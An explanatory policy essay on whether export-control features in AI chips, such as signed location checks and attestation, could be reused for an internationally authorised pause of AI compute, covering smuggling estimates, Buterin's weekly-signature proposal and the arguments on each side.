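# Could Export-Control Features on AI Chips Lead to Hardware That Can Pause AI?

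## Tracking exported chips and pausing AI: two uses of control built into hardware

Hardware controls on AI chips are features in the processor or its low-level software that let someone other than the owner learn about the chip or limit what it can do. US policymakers want to use them to find out whether legally exported chips have ended up in China. A smaller group, worried about AI that people can no longer control, wants to be able to slow AI development everywhere at once by making chips depend on a permission that expires. The two projects need some of the same parts, so work on the first might make the second easier to build.

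### AI chips and the firms that make them

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models in data centres. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units, or GPUs, which carry out huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at the same time. Training a model takes a great deal of arithmetic because it means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers to improve the model's output. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. One Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so it would need a little over 300 years to reach that threshold. Ten thousand H100s would need about twelve days, or in practice a few times longer, since chips rarely run at their peak. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*,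 puts the growth in training compute, or computing power, at a doubling about every six months.

This need for large numbers of chips makes AI easier for governments to control. Large clusters draw so much power that they are hard to hide, sellers can refuse to supply them, and regulators can count the operations they perform. Ansari notes that data and algorithms can't be controlled in these ways. The concentration of the chip industry matters at least as much. American firms, led by Nvidia, design most of the AI chips sold abroad. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and its most advanced work depends on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. Each of these steps takes plants costing billions of dollars and skills built up over decades, so few new firms enter the industry. China has tried hard to build its own. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the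 West on compute*, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered roughly a million GPUs to China that year.

### Export controls and how chips get around them

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began to require licences for sending the most advanced chips to China. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules a year later. The rules have changed so often since then that a chip can easily outlast several versions of those it was sold under. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme, lasted four months before BIS announced that it would not be enforced. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review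 for exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. In November 2026 BIS added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

Diversion means moving an exported chip to a place or user that its export terms do not allow. The way firms sell chips makes diversion easier. As Tavenner (2026) describes in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, a chip may pass from its designer to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches the end user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it. Factories outside the United States make most of these chips, so many never pass through American customs.

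In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of an American server maker, with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers and posed as their end user, and that a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment. When inspectors came, they allegedly found thousands of dummy servers, and the defendants are accused of using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from one machine or box to another. No court had ruled on the allegations when the Department published them, but they explain why officials want identification that can't be removed from the hardware.

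Some Chinese firms rent computing power from chips outside China. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, installed servers in Southeast Asia and rented them to Alibaba and others. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, calls such renting generally legal, though the November 2026 rule now requires a licence above a certain scale. In 2025, an Nvidia audit failed to find about 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. Location checks could help settle the dispute over the missing chips, but they would not flag rented chips, which stay where they were installed.

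### How many chips

Nobody knows how many chips have been diverted to China. Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together. That figure most likely comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), whose central estimate is 466,000 chips, with a 90% interval from 211,000 to nearly 1.1 million. The newsletter ChinaTalk gives a similar number, 452,000, but in H100-equivalents, which express computing power as a number of H100 chips. In that unit, Epoch AI's central estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the AI compute in China and about 3% of the world's.

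Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first added up every public allegation in indictments and the press, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted this for claims that might be false or chips that might never have arrived, and scaled it up for undetected smuggling. The second multiplied a guess at the number of grey-market vendors in China by a guess at what each one sells. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because both methods rely on press investigations and both have intervals so wide that they were very likely to overlap.

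The estimated total depends most on what share of smuggling has been detected. Epoch AI used 25% as its middle value, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and allowed for a range of 10% to 80%. If the share is 10%, the true total is ten times what investigators have found. Other evidence also suggests large-scale smuggling but doesn't establish the amount. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared customs records for 2024 and 2025 and found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. By contrast, Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, searched trade data for shipments that openly listed restricted Nvidia chips and found 50, worth about $13.4 million. It seems safe to say that hundreds of thousands of chips have been smuggled, but any more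 exact figure depends on modelling choices.

### Digital signatures

Almost every mechanism for tracking or pausing chips relies on digital signatures. A signer has two linked numbers, a secret key and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the secret key to compute a signature for a particular message. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact message. The check fails if even one character of the message has changed. Signing does not hide the message, which can be sent unencrypted.

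A toy version of RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, shows how signing works. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the secret key is 7. The signer signs the message "2" by raising 2 to the 7th power, which gives 128, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 29. Anyone with the public key can check the signature by cubing 29, which gives 24,389, and dividing by 33 again. The remainder is 2, the original message. A forger who wants the secret 7 has to split 33 into 3 times 11, which is easy. Real keys use a number of more than 600 digits, and no published method can split one that large on an ordinary computer in a useful amount of time.

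A signature stays valid forever, so someone could record an old signed message and replay it. The usual defence is to include in the signed message either a fresh random number from the checker or an expiry time.

Signatures can run in either direction between a chip and the outside world, and the two projects differ on exactly this point:

- **The chip signs and an outsider checks.** The manufacturer puts a secret key unique to that chip, its device identity key, inside the silicon, and keeps a list of the matching public keys. A server sends a random number, the chip returns it signed, and the server can tell which chip answered. A dummy server with a borrowed sticker has no key and cannot reply. With remote attestation the chip's signed statement also covers the firmware, the low-level software, that it is running.
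- **An outsider signs and the chip checks.** Here the chip holds only a public key. Manufacturers already work this way with software updates, since a chip will accept only firmware signed with the manufacturer's firmware signing key. A periodic licence, meaning a signed authorization that expires and without which the chip stops or slows, would use the same arrangement.

Tracking needs the first direction and a pause needs the second. Someone who pries open a chip and reads a public key cannot use it to produce signatures, though they might still find a way to make the chip skip the check. The firmware signing key is especially powerful because, if the code that does the checking is itself firmware, whoever holds that key can rewrite it.

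A signature check built into a chip may not stay secure for the chip's lifetime. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) reports that in early December 2026 the US National Security Agency and major technology companies urged organizations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI put current systems at risk. Common signature schemes depend on the same kinds of hard problem as common encryption. A chip with its key and checking circuit fixed in silicon cannot switch schemes through a software update, as a website can.

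### Buterin's weekly signatures

The best-known design for a pause comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In *d/acc* (Buterin, January 2025), he asked what regulation he would support if AI risk were high and superintelligence perhaps five years away. The title is his shorthand for speeding up defensive technologies without concentrating power, so he might not be expected to favor central controls. His first choice was legal liability for harm. He would turn to the hardware scheme if he became convinced that liability was too weak.

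One proposal would put a trusted chip in every industrial-scale AI machine. The machine could keep running only if it received signatures each week from all three of a set of major international bodies, at least one of which must have no military affiliation. Consumer hardware would be exempt. The aim is to be able to cut the world's available compute by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment, to give people time to prepare.

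The signatures would be device-independent, so one signed message would work on every chip. Once the signers had published the message, any owner could copy it to any machine, and the signers would have no practical way to keep one country's data centres running while stopping another's. As an optional safeguard against signatures being passed secretly to a favoured user, Buterin suggests that the chip could also require a zero-knowledge proof (a way to prove a statement without revealing anything further) that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain.

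His reasons are partly about stopping AI and partly about limiting the people who stop it. He expects militaries to be the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and he expects any ordinary safety law to exempt them. A technical lock on all machines at once makes exemptions hard, and it burdens developers little until somebody uses it. Aiming to cut compute by 90 to 99%, instead of 100%, removes any need to put spy chips in laptops or coerce small countries, and the nuisance of going online every week would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to consumers. He also thinks hardware rules will stay useful longer than rules tied to training costs, because the quality of AI has depended heavily on compute across several generations of the technology. He thinks the difference between leaving a tenth of the compute and leaving a hundredth could decide whether people can stop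 a runaway system.

Buterin acknowledges that the scheme has holes and calls it a temporary stopgap, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. He does not name the signers or say how to choose them. Requiring all three signatures means that any one body can halt the world's AI data centres by failing to sign, whether out of alarm, because of a political quarrel or because hackers have knocked it offline. That is a reasonable default for someone who mainly fears a pause that comes too late, but a hospital or bank that runs on the same machines would disagree.

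### The two purposes compared

Buterin contrasts his plan with export controls, which he says have a "we trust our side, but not the other side" philosophy. The main attempt to write tracking into law is the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require ways of checking whether exported AI chips have been diverted. The bill differs from Buterin's plan on nearly every point that matters to a chip's owner.

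| | Tracking exported chips | Buterin's weekly signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Foreign buyers, and the firms that sell to them | Every owner of industrial AI hardware, the signers' own governments included |
| When a check fails | Somebody investigates and the chip keeps running | All the machines stop |
| Who decides | The exporting company and BIS, under US law | Any one of three international bodies |
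| Where the secret keys sit | Inside each chip | With the signers |

Under the bill, companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports it. This arrangement does not involve switching chips off.

Much of the disagreement is about a third possibility between tracking and pausing, in which each licence is valid for only one chip. The issuer could then use the same expiring signature to refuse one owner and supply another. A government that already has a register of chips and their identity keys would find such licences easier to run. Supporters of strict export enforcement may see them as a natural upgrade, but Buterin designed his scheme to rule them out.

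The other difficulty is how much compute the feature reaches. A pause that removes 90% of the world's AI compute needs a covered share, the fraction of that compute the feature reaches, of at least 90%. An export rule does not apply to a chip that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Texas. A chip diverted from Singapore to Shenzhen is a failure for export control but hardly matters for a pause, because a device-independent licence stops the chip in either place as long as the lock inside it still works.

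The rest of this text examines whether the features now being built for export enforcement would supply the keys, firmware channels and institutions that an internationally authorized pause would need. On one view, they would, and a pause has no other realistic way to get them. On the opposing view, they would give one country control of the keys and give every other country, China first, a reason to refuse any chip that accepts commands signed by a foreign authority.

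## The case for starting with export compliance, and the case against

Export enforcement has funding and political support that a worldwide pause lacks. Some people who want a pause therefore see export features as a stepping stone, because governments will pay for the hardware now and a treaty could reuse it. Others expect the features to entrench one country's control. Another worry is that buyers and rivals who see the first step as hostile will refuse every later one. Governments may also have to agree on a pause before chip features can do much to support it.

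### Export features as a stepping stone

The argument goes back to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip if its firmware was out of date or if it lacked a current operating licence where the rules required one. They described export enforcement as a promising near-term use, and enforcing the terms of future international agreements as a later one. Once the features are in the chips, they wrote, "they need not be used immediately".

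They argue for starting early because a government that waited until it needed the controls would not have them ready. They estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years, mostly to make the hardware withstand attacks by its owner.

Export law also offers a way to get this engineering done without public money. Export restrictions cost chipmakers a lot of revenue, so CNAS suggested that the Commerce Department promise future access to foreign markets to firms that build a specified set of security features. This may be the strongest part of the argument because it explains why a company would build the features, while most writing on the subject explains why they would be useful. A treaty body could not make the same offer because it would not control market access.

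Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sets out the fullest sequence of steps, modelled on the nuclear inspection agency (the IAEA) and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the NPT). Governments would first give each advanced chip a unique ID and record its transfers in a registry, which could start with reports from only six companies. They would then hold the last registered owner responsible for a missing chip and audit suppliers at random. Later chips would carry features such as location checks and remote enforcement. Finally, participating states would refuse advanced chips to any country that had not joined an international AI agency and met its safety rules. Each stage helps export enforcement by itself, so governments could begin without committing to the final stage.

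By 2026 the early stages had political support. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal year 2027, and a House committee approved the Chip Security Act unanimously in March. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes ten ways to check exports that could work within about a year, nine of which need no new feature in the chip. They include site visits, video walkthroughs, customer vetting and audits by accredited outside firms. Avellar and Grunewald argue that export control is "an opportunity to test the mechanisms" that wider AI agreements might need. A treaty might therefore inherit more than chip features. An inspector who has learned to tell a working server from a dummy could do the same job for an international body, and other countries might accept an outside auditor more easily than a US official.

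Avellar and Grunewald add that diversion makes a later agreement harder to verify, because diverted chips are hard to track or reclaim. The point is sound, but by Epoch AI's estimate, the chips smuggled into China so far amount to well under the tenth of world compute that Buterin's plan might leave running.

Some supporters of a pause accept the stepping-stone reasoning. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) complains that the bill allows but does not require the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of each exported advanced chip. Rehman, who hopes for a pause treaty and disclaims any legal expertise, would require the records because they "could prove super useful for treaty verification later". *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further and treats expiring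 licences, chip registries and export controls as parts of a single system. It compares the system's technical, tracing and legal sides to the legs of a tripod, which is liable to fall if one is missing.

But the export controls in that paper come from a multilateral council convened under the G7, the OECD or the UN. The paper gives a reason to want export controls in a pause regime, but that isn't a reason to expect American controls to grow into one.

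Starting with export compliance may also lead to something other than a pause. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which drew on a 2024 workshop of hardware-security, machine-learning and policy researchers, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) wrote that location checks could over time "underpin international agreements restricting access to advanced AI hardware" to those who follow responsible standards. That describes a club with conditions of entry, which is also where Belfield's path ends. Even the licences in Al Ramiah and colleagues work chip by chip, since the issuer can refuse renewal to a chip that has moved to a prohibited country or belongs to a disallowed owner.

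An issuer of device-specific licences could still pause everyone by refusing licences for every chip at once, but the mechanism would not force it to include its own chips. The published versions of the stepping-stone argument therefore support conditional access better than they support Buterin's all-or-nothing pause.

### Entrenchment

Buterin's worry about export controls is that a government will apply the tools to everyone but itself. He doesn't object to the tools themselves. In *d/acc*, just before he describes the weekly signatures, he lists registering hardware and verifying its location among the concrete proposals for a pause. The same location check could serve export controls or a pause.

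His example is a plan from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. As Buterin describes it, the United States would race ahead until its lead was decisive, then pressure China into a treaty capping how many machines China may run. Buterin thinks this could combine the flaws of a race between several powers with those of centralisation. During the race, each side has reason to cut corners because the loser will have to live under the winner's terms, and afterwards nobody can check the winner. He would rather "limit everyone on an equal footing" and do the hard work of getting countries to cooperate on that.

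Buterin wrote this in January 2025, months before the Chip Security Act reached Congress, and he does not discuss location checks under export law, so the full entrenchment argument is partly a reconstruction. The argument is that export enforcement puts the chip records, update channels and trained staff in American agencies and companies, which makes selective control easier for Washington. A universal pause would require Washington to give up that selectivity and accept hardware that could pause its own data centres. The better selective control works, the more Washington would lose by giving it up.

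An episode from 2026 lends this some support. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a US letter that required Anthropic to obtain a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. Foreign users regained access to the more widely used model on 1 July, with tighter guardrails. A year earlier Washington had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, the first to put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control, but *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that the underlying statute stayed in force. Allies got no exemption for being allies. A government that buys American chips might reasonably expect similar treatment if Washington held the keys to the chips' expiring licences.

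Belfield accepts part of this criticism, conceding that other countries might see a chip agreement on the nuclear model as unfairly dividing those allowed a dangerous capability from those denied it. Belfield also thinks an AI agency made up of US allies, without China, is more likely. But Belfield replies that existing controls already shut China out, whereas the agreement would at least offer it a way back in. This reply was stronger in 2024 than it is today, because BIS now reviews exports of the H200 to China case by case.

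O'Gara and colleagues also argue that regulators might need fewer blanket bans if the features let them reliably see where chips were and what they were doing. They add that governments might need extremely high confidence before rolling back their controls.

A harder problem for Buterin's side is that most of the chips are American designs, so requiring a signature check in them takes either American law or the companies' consent, no matter who holds the keys. Even a pause that applied equally to everyone would need Washington's involvement at some point. The entrenchment argument is therefore much stronger as a warning about which powers the first law grants than as a reason to keep the United States out.

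### Resistance

Nobody seems to have published the resistance argument in full, so it has to be pieced together from warnings in several works, most of which favour chip features. In this argument, a government introduces a feature and says openly that it is aimed at a rival. Foreign buyers come to associate such features with foreign control, so they invest in chips without them and write rules against them. When somebody proposes a neutral version years later, with several countries holding the keys, the buyers have both a reason to refuse and another supplier.

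The best historical support comes from the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed in the 1990s for telecommunications equipment. Its built-in back door would have let authorised officials access people's voice messages. Worries about privacy and about leaks through weaknesses in the technology kept it from being widely adopted. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that the public and researchers will be wary of anything that sounds similar, and that plans for monitoring AI hardware may also fail unless they include strong protections against government abuse.

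Other states could also distrust the design itself. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite long-standing speculation that the NSA planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They think careful international review of an existing design could settle most such worries, but that sufficiently suspicious states might accept only a design made from scratch. If so, American export features would save those states little work, and might have made them more suspicious.

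However, hardware that checks signatures has spread almost everywhere since the Clipper chip failed. CNAS cites iPhones that block unauthorised apps, Google servers that prove nobody has tampered with them, and games that use a security module to catch cheats. Buyers put up with these locks when the vendor holds the key and they get something in return. The Clipper chip seems to have discredited government back doors but not secure hardware in general.

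Buyers' resistance also depends on their alternatives. CNAS warns that far-reaching export bans could alienate partner countries and lead supply chains to drop American parts, and it offers chip features as the remedy. A buyer will probably accept a chip with a location check if the alternative is no chip at all, but may refuse it if an unlocked chip of similar quality is on sale. So the resistance argument should get stronger as Chinese chips improve, and it is weakest where the feature comes with access that the buyer would otherwise have lost.

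Critics of tracking do not necessarily think it would spoil a later treaty. Hoefer (2025), a Washington government-relations strategist, argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that location tracking is infeasible at scale, would create new targets for hackers and would burden law-abiding American firms more than smugglers. He prefers better customer vetting, closer oversight of resellers and diplomacy with allies. Nvidia has since confirmed that it is building location-verification software, which weakens his claim about feasibility.

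### Agreement first

A pause would bind even the strongest governments, and no chip feature can make a government willing to accept that. On this view, the agreement has to come first. Governments that signed it could then order chipmakers to build the hardware it required. Until then, whoever controls the features will use them for other purposes.

This argument is also scattered across works that mostly make other points. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) states its premise most directly, arguing that governance through hardware is limited more by adoption than by technical feasibility. Al Ramiah and colleagues say they do not assume the political will exists, and offer their design as an account of what a pause would require. Aarne and Petrie expect that an international body would eventually have to standardise a trusted design, oversee its production and keep a register of chips and data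 centres. That body would probably start with an interim standard built on existing technology, which leaves export features a role only as a stopgap.

The nuclear case that Belfield uses as a model fits this view rather well. In Belfield's account, the IAEA came first, in 1957. The NPT, which limited exports to states outside the inspection system, followed about a decade later, and the model agreement on inspections came thirteen years after the IAEA's founding. Belfield's path for AI reverses this order, starting with export controls that one country imposed in 2022 and leading to an agency that does not yet exist. One precedent can't show that the reverse order fails, but the nuclear history supports the stepping-stone argument less than the comparison suggests.

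An agreement signed before there is hardware to support it could collapse as soon as one large member changed its mind. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers an arrangement in which countries share a list of restricted destinations and sellers need a licence from an international authority, and judges that it would be hard to protect against a member who later decides to break it.

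The main objection to waiting is that chips take years to design and replace, while governments might agree only after a frightening incident. O'Gara and colleagues therefore argue that technical research cannot be purely reactive and should produce tools that governments can choose whether to use. Someone who thinks agreement must come first could accept this and still oppose deployment under export law, because research on tamper-proofing or on licences with several signers doesn't require anyone to start tracking foreign customers.

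### Why shared parts do not settle the question

Two projects can use the same parts without one making the other more likely. The chance of a working pause depends at least on whether governments agree to one and whether suitable hardware is ready if they do. Multiplying the probabilities of the two gives a rough estimate.

To illustrate the tradeoff with invented numbers, suppose that without export features there is a 10% chance of agreement and a 30% chance that the hardware would be ready. The chance of a working pause is then 3%. If export features raise the chance of readiness to 60% without changing the chance of agreement, the chance of a working pause doubles to 6%. If they also provoke enough resistance to halve the chance of agreement, the chance of a working pause falls back to 3%.

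The result depends heavily on how likely the hardware was to be ready anyway. If that chance were already 60%, even raising it to 100% would multiply the chance of a pause by only five thirds, and a drop in the chance of agreement from 10% to below 6% would make a pause less likely overall.

This matters because many of the shared parts already exist. CNAS says that chips from the leading firms have many of the required functions, which customers use for ordinary security. Companies would have built device keys and signed firmware without any export law. Export enforcement can add what the market would not supply by itself, chiefly resistance to tampering by the owner, a registry of who has which chip, and trained inspectors. Those are worth having, but they are only some of the parts the two projects share.

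The features could also make an agreement more likely. CNAS argues that trustworthy checks would widen the range of agreements countries could consider, and O'Gara and colleagues expect that states would be more willing to cooperate if they were confident in one another's compliance. This is plausible because a government that can't verify a pause has good reason not to sign one. But the other side would have to trust the checks, which export enforcement doesn't require. To enforce export controls, the United States needs only to satisfy itself that a chip in Malaysia is still there, while a pause agreement would also require satisfying China about chips in Texas.

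### Five points of disagreement

The arguments come apart on five questions, and on each one evidence could shift a reasonable person.

A pause may be able to use only part of a tracking system. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a firmware off-switch on existing security hardware as the quickest route, but one that sophisticated physical attacks on a single weak point could defeat. It therefore proposes putting thousands of small security blocks throughout future chips, each checking for authorisation separately. Tracking would help pay for the firmware switch but does little for the stronger design. Aarne and Petrie doubt that commercial designs would be secure enough for a treaty, because chipmakers rush products to market and plan for less capable attackers than states.

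A good test of the stepping-stone argument would be for a manufacturer to add an expiring licence to chips it has already sold, then pay skilled attackers to try to break it in public. If the licence held for years, the argument would be much stronger. If the attackers broke it with few resources, a treaty would need new chips anyway.

**Legal scope.** Export law covers chips that leave the country, but a pause would also have to cover those that stay. The registry that Avellar and Grunewald propose would ideally include American exports and re-exports from third countries, which would still leave out the largest American data centres. In practice, the features could reach domestic chips too if chipmakers found it cheaper to sell the same product everywhere. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests that manufacturers would prefer one multilateral standard to several compliance lines. Chips sold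 inside the United States with the same features switched on would be evidence of this wider scope, while export-only versions would suggest that the scope will stay narrow.

Official protests are weak evidence for the resistance argument, because a government can denounce a feature and keep buying the chips. Chip orders are better evidence, especially from countries that can choose between comparable chips with and without the feature. If those buyers moved away from chips with the feature once it became compulsory, the argument would look right.

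Offering buyers incentives would also test whether they will accept governed chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes subsidised pilots in places such as national health systems and agricultural advisory services, where the benefits are visible and the political risk is low. A poor response even to subsidised chips would suggest that later versions would also struggle to win acceptance.

The details of the first deployments matter more than anyone's stated intentions about who will hold the keys. O'Gara and colleagues suggest designing chips to reject any update to the control mechanism unless several countries have agreed to it. A pilot in which an allied government co-signed updates would be evidence against the entrenchment argument, while several generations of chips under the sole control of American companies and BIS would support it.

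Sharing the keys would not be enough if other countries didn't trust the chip itself. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to confirm that a factory has made a chip as designed. It finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection and recommends layering several. If outside inspectors could reliably find flaws deliberately planted in test chips, one country's hardware would be easier for others to accept.

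The case for starting with export compliance is strongest if dangerous AI systems are far enough away that there is time to build the features, but too close to wait for a treaty before beginning. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a forecast that leading labs could cross critical danger thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. Rehman estimates that under the Chip Security Act, improved security mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. If both are right, export law would come too late to contribute much, and only features that chipmakers install ahead of the deadlines would help. If dangerous systems are ten or fifteen years away, as long as the nuclear agency took to settle its inspection rules, governments would have time to agree first and order the hardware afterwards. The actual delivery dates of the first compulsory features would show whether a timeline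 between these two is realistic.

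## What location checks, attestation and usage reports put on a chip

An exporter may have to show where a chip is, who has it and what they use it for. Avellar and Grunewald sort these checks into end-location, end-user and end-use verification. A chip can supply good evidence of its location and some evidence of its use. It holds no information about who owns it, so vetting buyers still requires paperwork and site visits. The features that produce this evidence need little or no new hardware, because they mostly reuse keys already in the chip, but they only work if the owner leaves the chip connected.

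### Timing a signed reply

Ping-based location verification uses the speed of light to limit where a chip can be. It needs a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, and a chip with a device identity key. A check runs like this:

1. The landmark server picks a random number, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with its device identity key and sends the signature back.
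3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on file for that chip.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

No signal can outrun light, so if the round trip took a time t, the chip is at most

d = c × t / 2

away from the server. Here c is the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, and the division by two is there because the signal has to go out and come back. A reply after 5 milliseconds (ms) puts the chip within 750 km. Light moves more slowly in glass, at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the signal went through optical fibre all the way, the chip is within 500 km.

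Singapore and Shenzhen are about 2,600 km apart. A round trip between them takes at least 17 ms at the speed of light in a vacuum and about 26 ms in fibre. A chip that responds to a Singapore server in 5 ms is therefore not in Shenzhen, whatever its owner has done to the network. Sanya, on Hainan, is closer to Singapore, at about 2,000 km, so only a response within about 13 ms rules it out.

Radio waves cross air at almost the full speed of light, faster than signals travel through fibre, so an owner with a radio link could keep a chip farther away than a limit based on fibre speed implies. A cautious verifier therefore uses 300 km per millisecond and accepts a looser bound on the chip's distance.

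An owner can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer. Extra cable, a slow router or a deliberate pause all add time. Suppose a smuggler keeps a chip in Shenzhen and puts a relay computer in Singapore, next to the landmark server. The relay receives the random number almost at once, but it has no key to sign it with, so it has to forward the number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which takes at least 17 ms. The smuggler can't prepare the signature in advance because nobody knows the number until the server sends it. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* adds that interference only widens the area where the chip might be, and that a suspiciously wide area is a reason to alert the authorities.

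This guarantee covers only the maximum distance. Some methods estimate the chip's position more precisely from typical internet delays, but they are easier to fool. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the example of dark fibre, private cable that carries no other traffic. Signals on it avoid the usual congestion and detours, so an estimate that assumed ordinary routing would place the chip closer to the server than it is.

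The measured time also includes the time the chip takes to compute its signature. Each millisecond adds 150 km to the distance bound, and a small security processor may need several milliseconds to produce a signature. Designers can shorten the delay by having the chip and the server agree on a temporary shared secret beforehand, which the chip confirms with its device key. The timed reply then needs only a much quicker calculation.

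### How close the servers have to be

Networks are much slower than light, so a server has to allow for delays in replies from honest chips. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* gives an example in which the nearest forbidden location is about 900 km from the server. Light takes 6 ms to get there and back, so the server must reject any reply that takes longer than that. If the network takes 0.03 ms per kilometre of the round trip, about nine times as long as light, an honest chip can meet the limit only if it is within 100 km of the server.

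A network of landmarks therefore has to be fairly dense. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks would give good accuracy worldwide, and a scheme covering only a few countries would presumably need far fewer. Data centres near a border are harder to verify. If a forbidden country begins 100 km away, the server has to reject any reply that takes longer than about two thirds of a millisecond, which in practice means putting the landmark in the same city or building as the chips. Somebody then has to make sure the owner can't move the landmark.

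Timing from one landmark places the chip within a circle around it, and using several landmarks narrows the location to where all the circles overlap. IAPS puts the accuracy of timing methods at between about 10 and 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites a figure of about 20 miles at best from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Twenty miles corresponds to about a fifth of a millisecond, which leaves little room for network delay.

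A location check can show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not whether it is in an approved data centre or an unapproved one across town. It would therefore probably miss a chip that a buyer passed on locally.

GPS is far more precise, to within about 3 to 100 metres, but the device works out and reports its own position, and IAPS notes that equipment costing about $200 can fake the satellite signals. The signals may also be unreliable inside a data centre. For export control, a rough limit on a chip's location is more useful than a GPS position if the limit is hard to fake.

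### Silent chips

The server can't estimate the chip's distance if the chip doesn't reply. An owner can block the traffic or run the machines offline, and the chips will keep computing. IAPS cites mobile phones as a familiar example of remote checking, because every phone has a unique number and networks can refuse to connect one reported stolen. Unlike a phone, which is close to useless without a network, a cluster of AI chips can still train a model offline.

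Missing location reports can still help investigators. IAPS suggests that regulators look at chips that have never reported a location and chips that have stopped reporting. Regulators could also look for changes in a chip's usual response time. If a chip has always answered in 3 ms and now takes 30 ms, somebody may have moved it, although a new network route could also cause the delay.

A chip's silence is weaker evidence of smuggling when many legally held chips are silent too. Suppose, for illustration, that exporters ship 100,000 chips, smugglers divert 1,000 of them and keep them all offline, and 5% of the remaining 99,000 are also silent because of firewalls, repairs or storage. About 17% of the 5,950 silent chips would then be diverted, compared with 1% of all chips. That would help investigators choose which sites to visit, but it's nowhere near enough to accuse anyone. The evidence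 would be much stronger if all the chips that one small reseller bought went silent in the same week.

A location check works well for clearing honest owners who cooperate. It can also narrow the search for smuggled chips, but it leaves them running. IAPS mentions a separate feature, region locking, which would disable a chip whose location nobody could verify. Nvidia's location software does not include it.

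### When the key leaves the chip

The timed reply measures the distance to the device identity key, which is normally inside the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access to the chip might be able to extract the key. Another computer near the landmark could then use it to answer in the chip's place.

One proposal is to identify chips by hardware fingerprints instead of keys. These fingerprints are measurable quirks that distinguish one GPU from another, and in small-scale tests they re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy. It isn't clear how well this would work across millions of chips, since a larger population contains more near-duplicates and a chip's behaviour may drift as it ages. Fingerprints look useful as a second check, but not yet as a replacement for keys.

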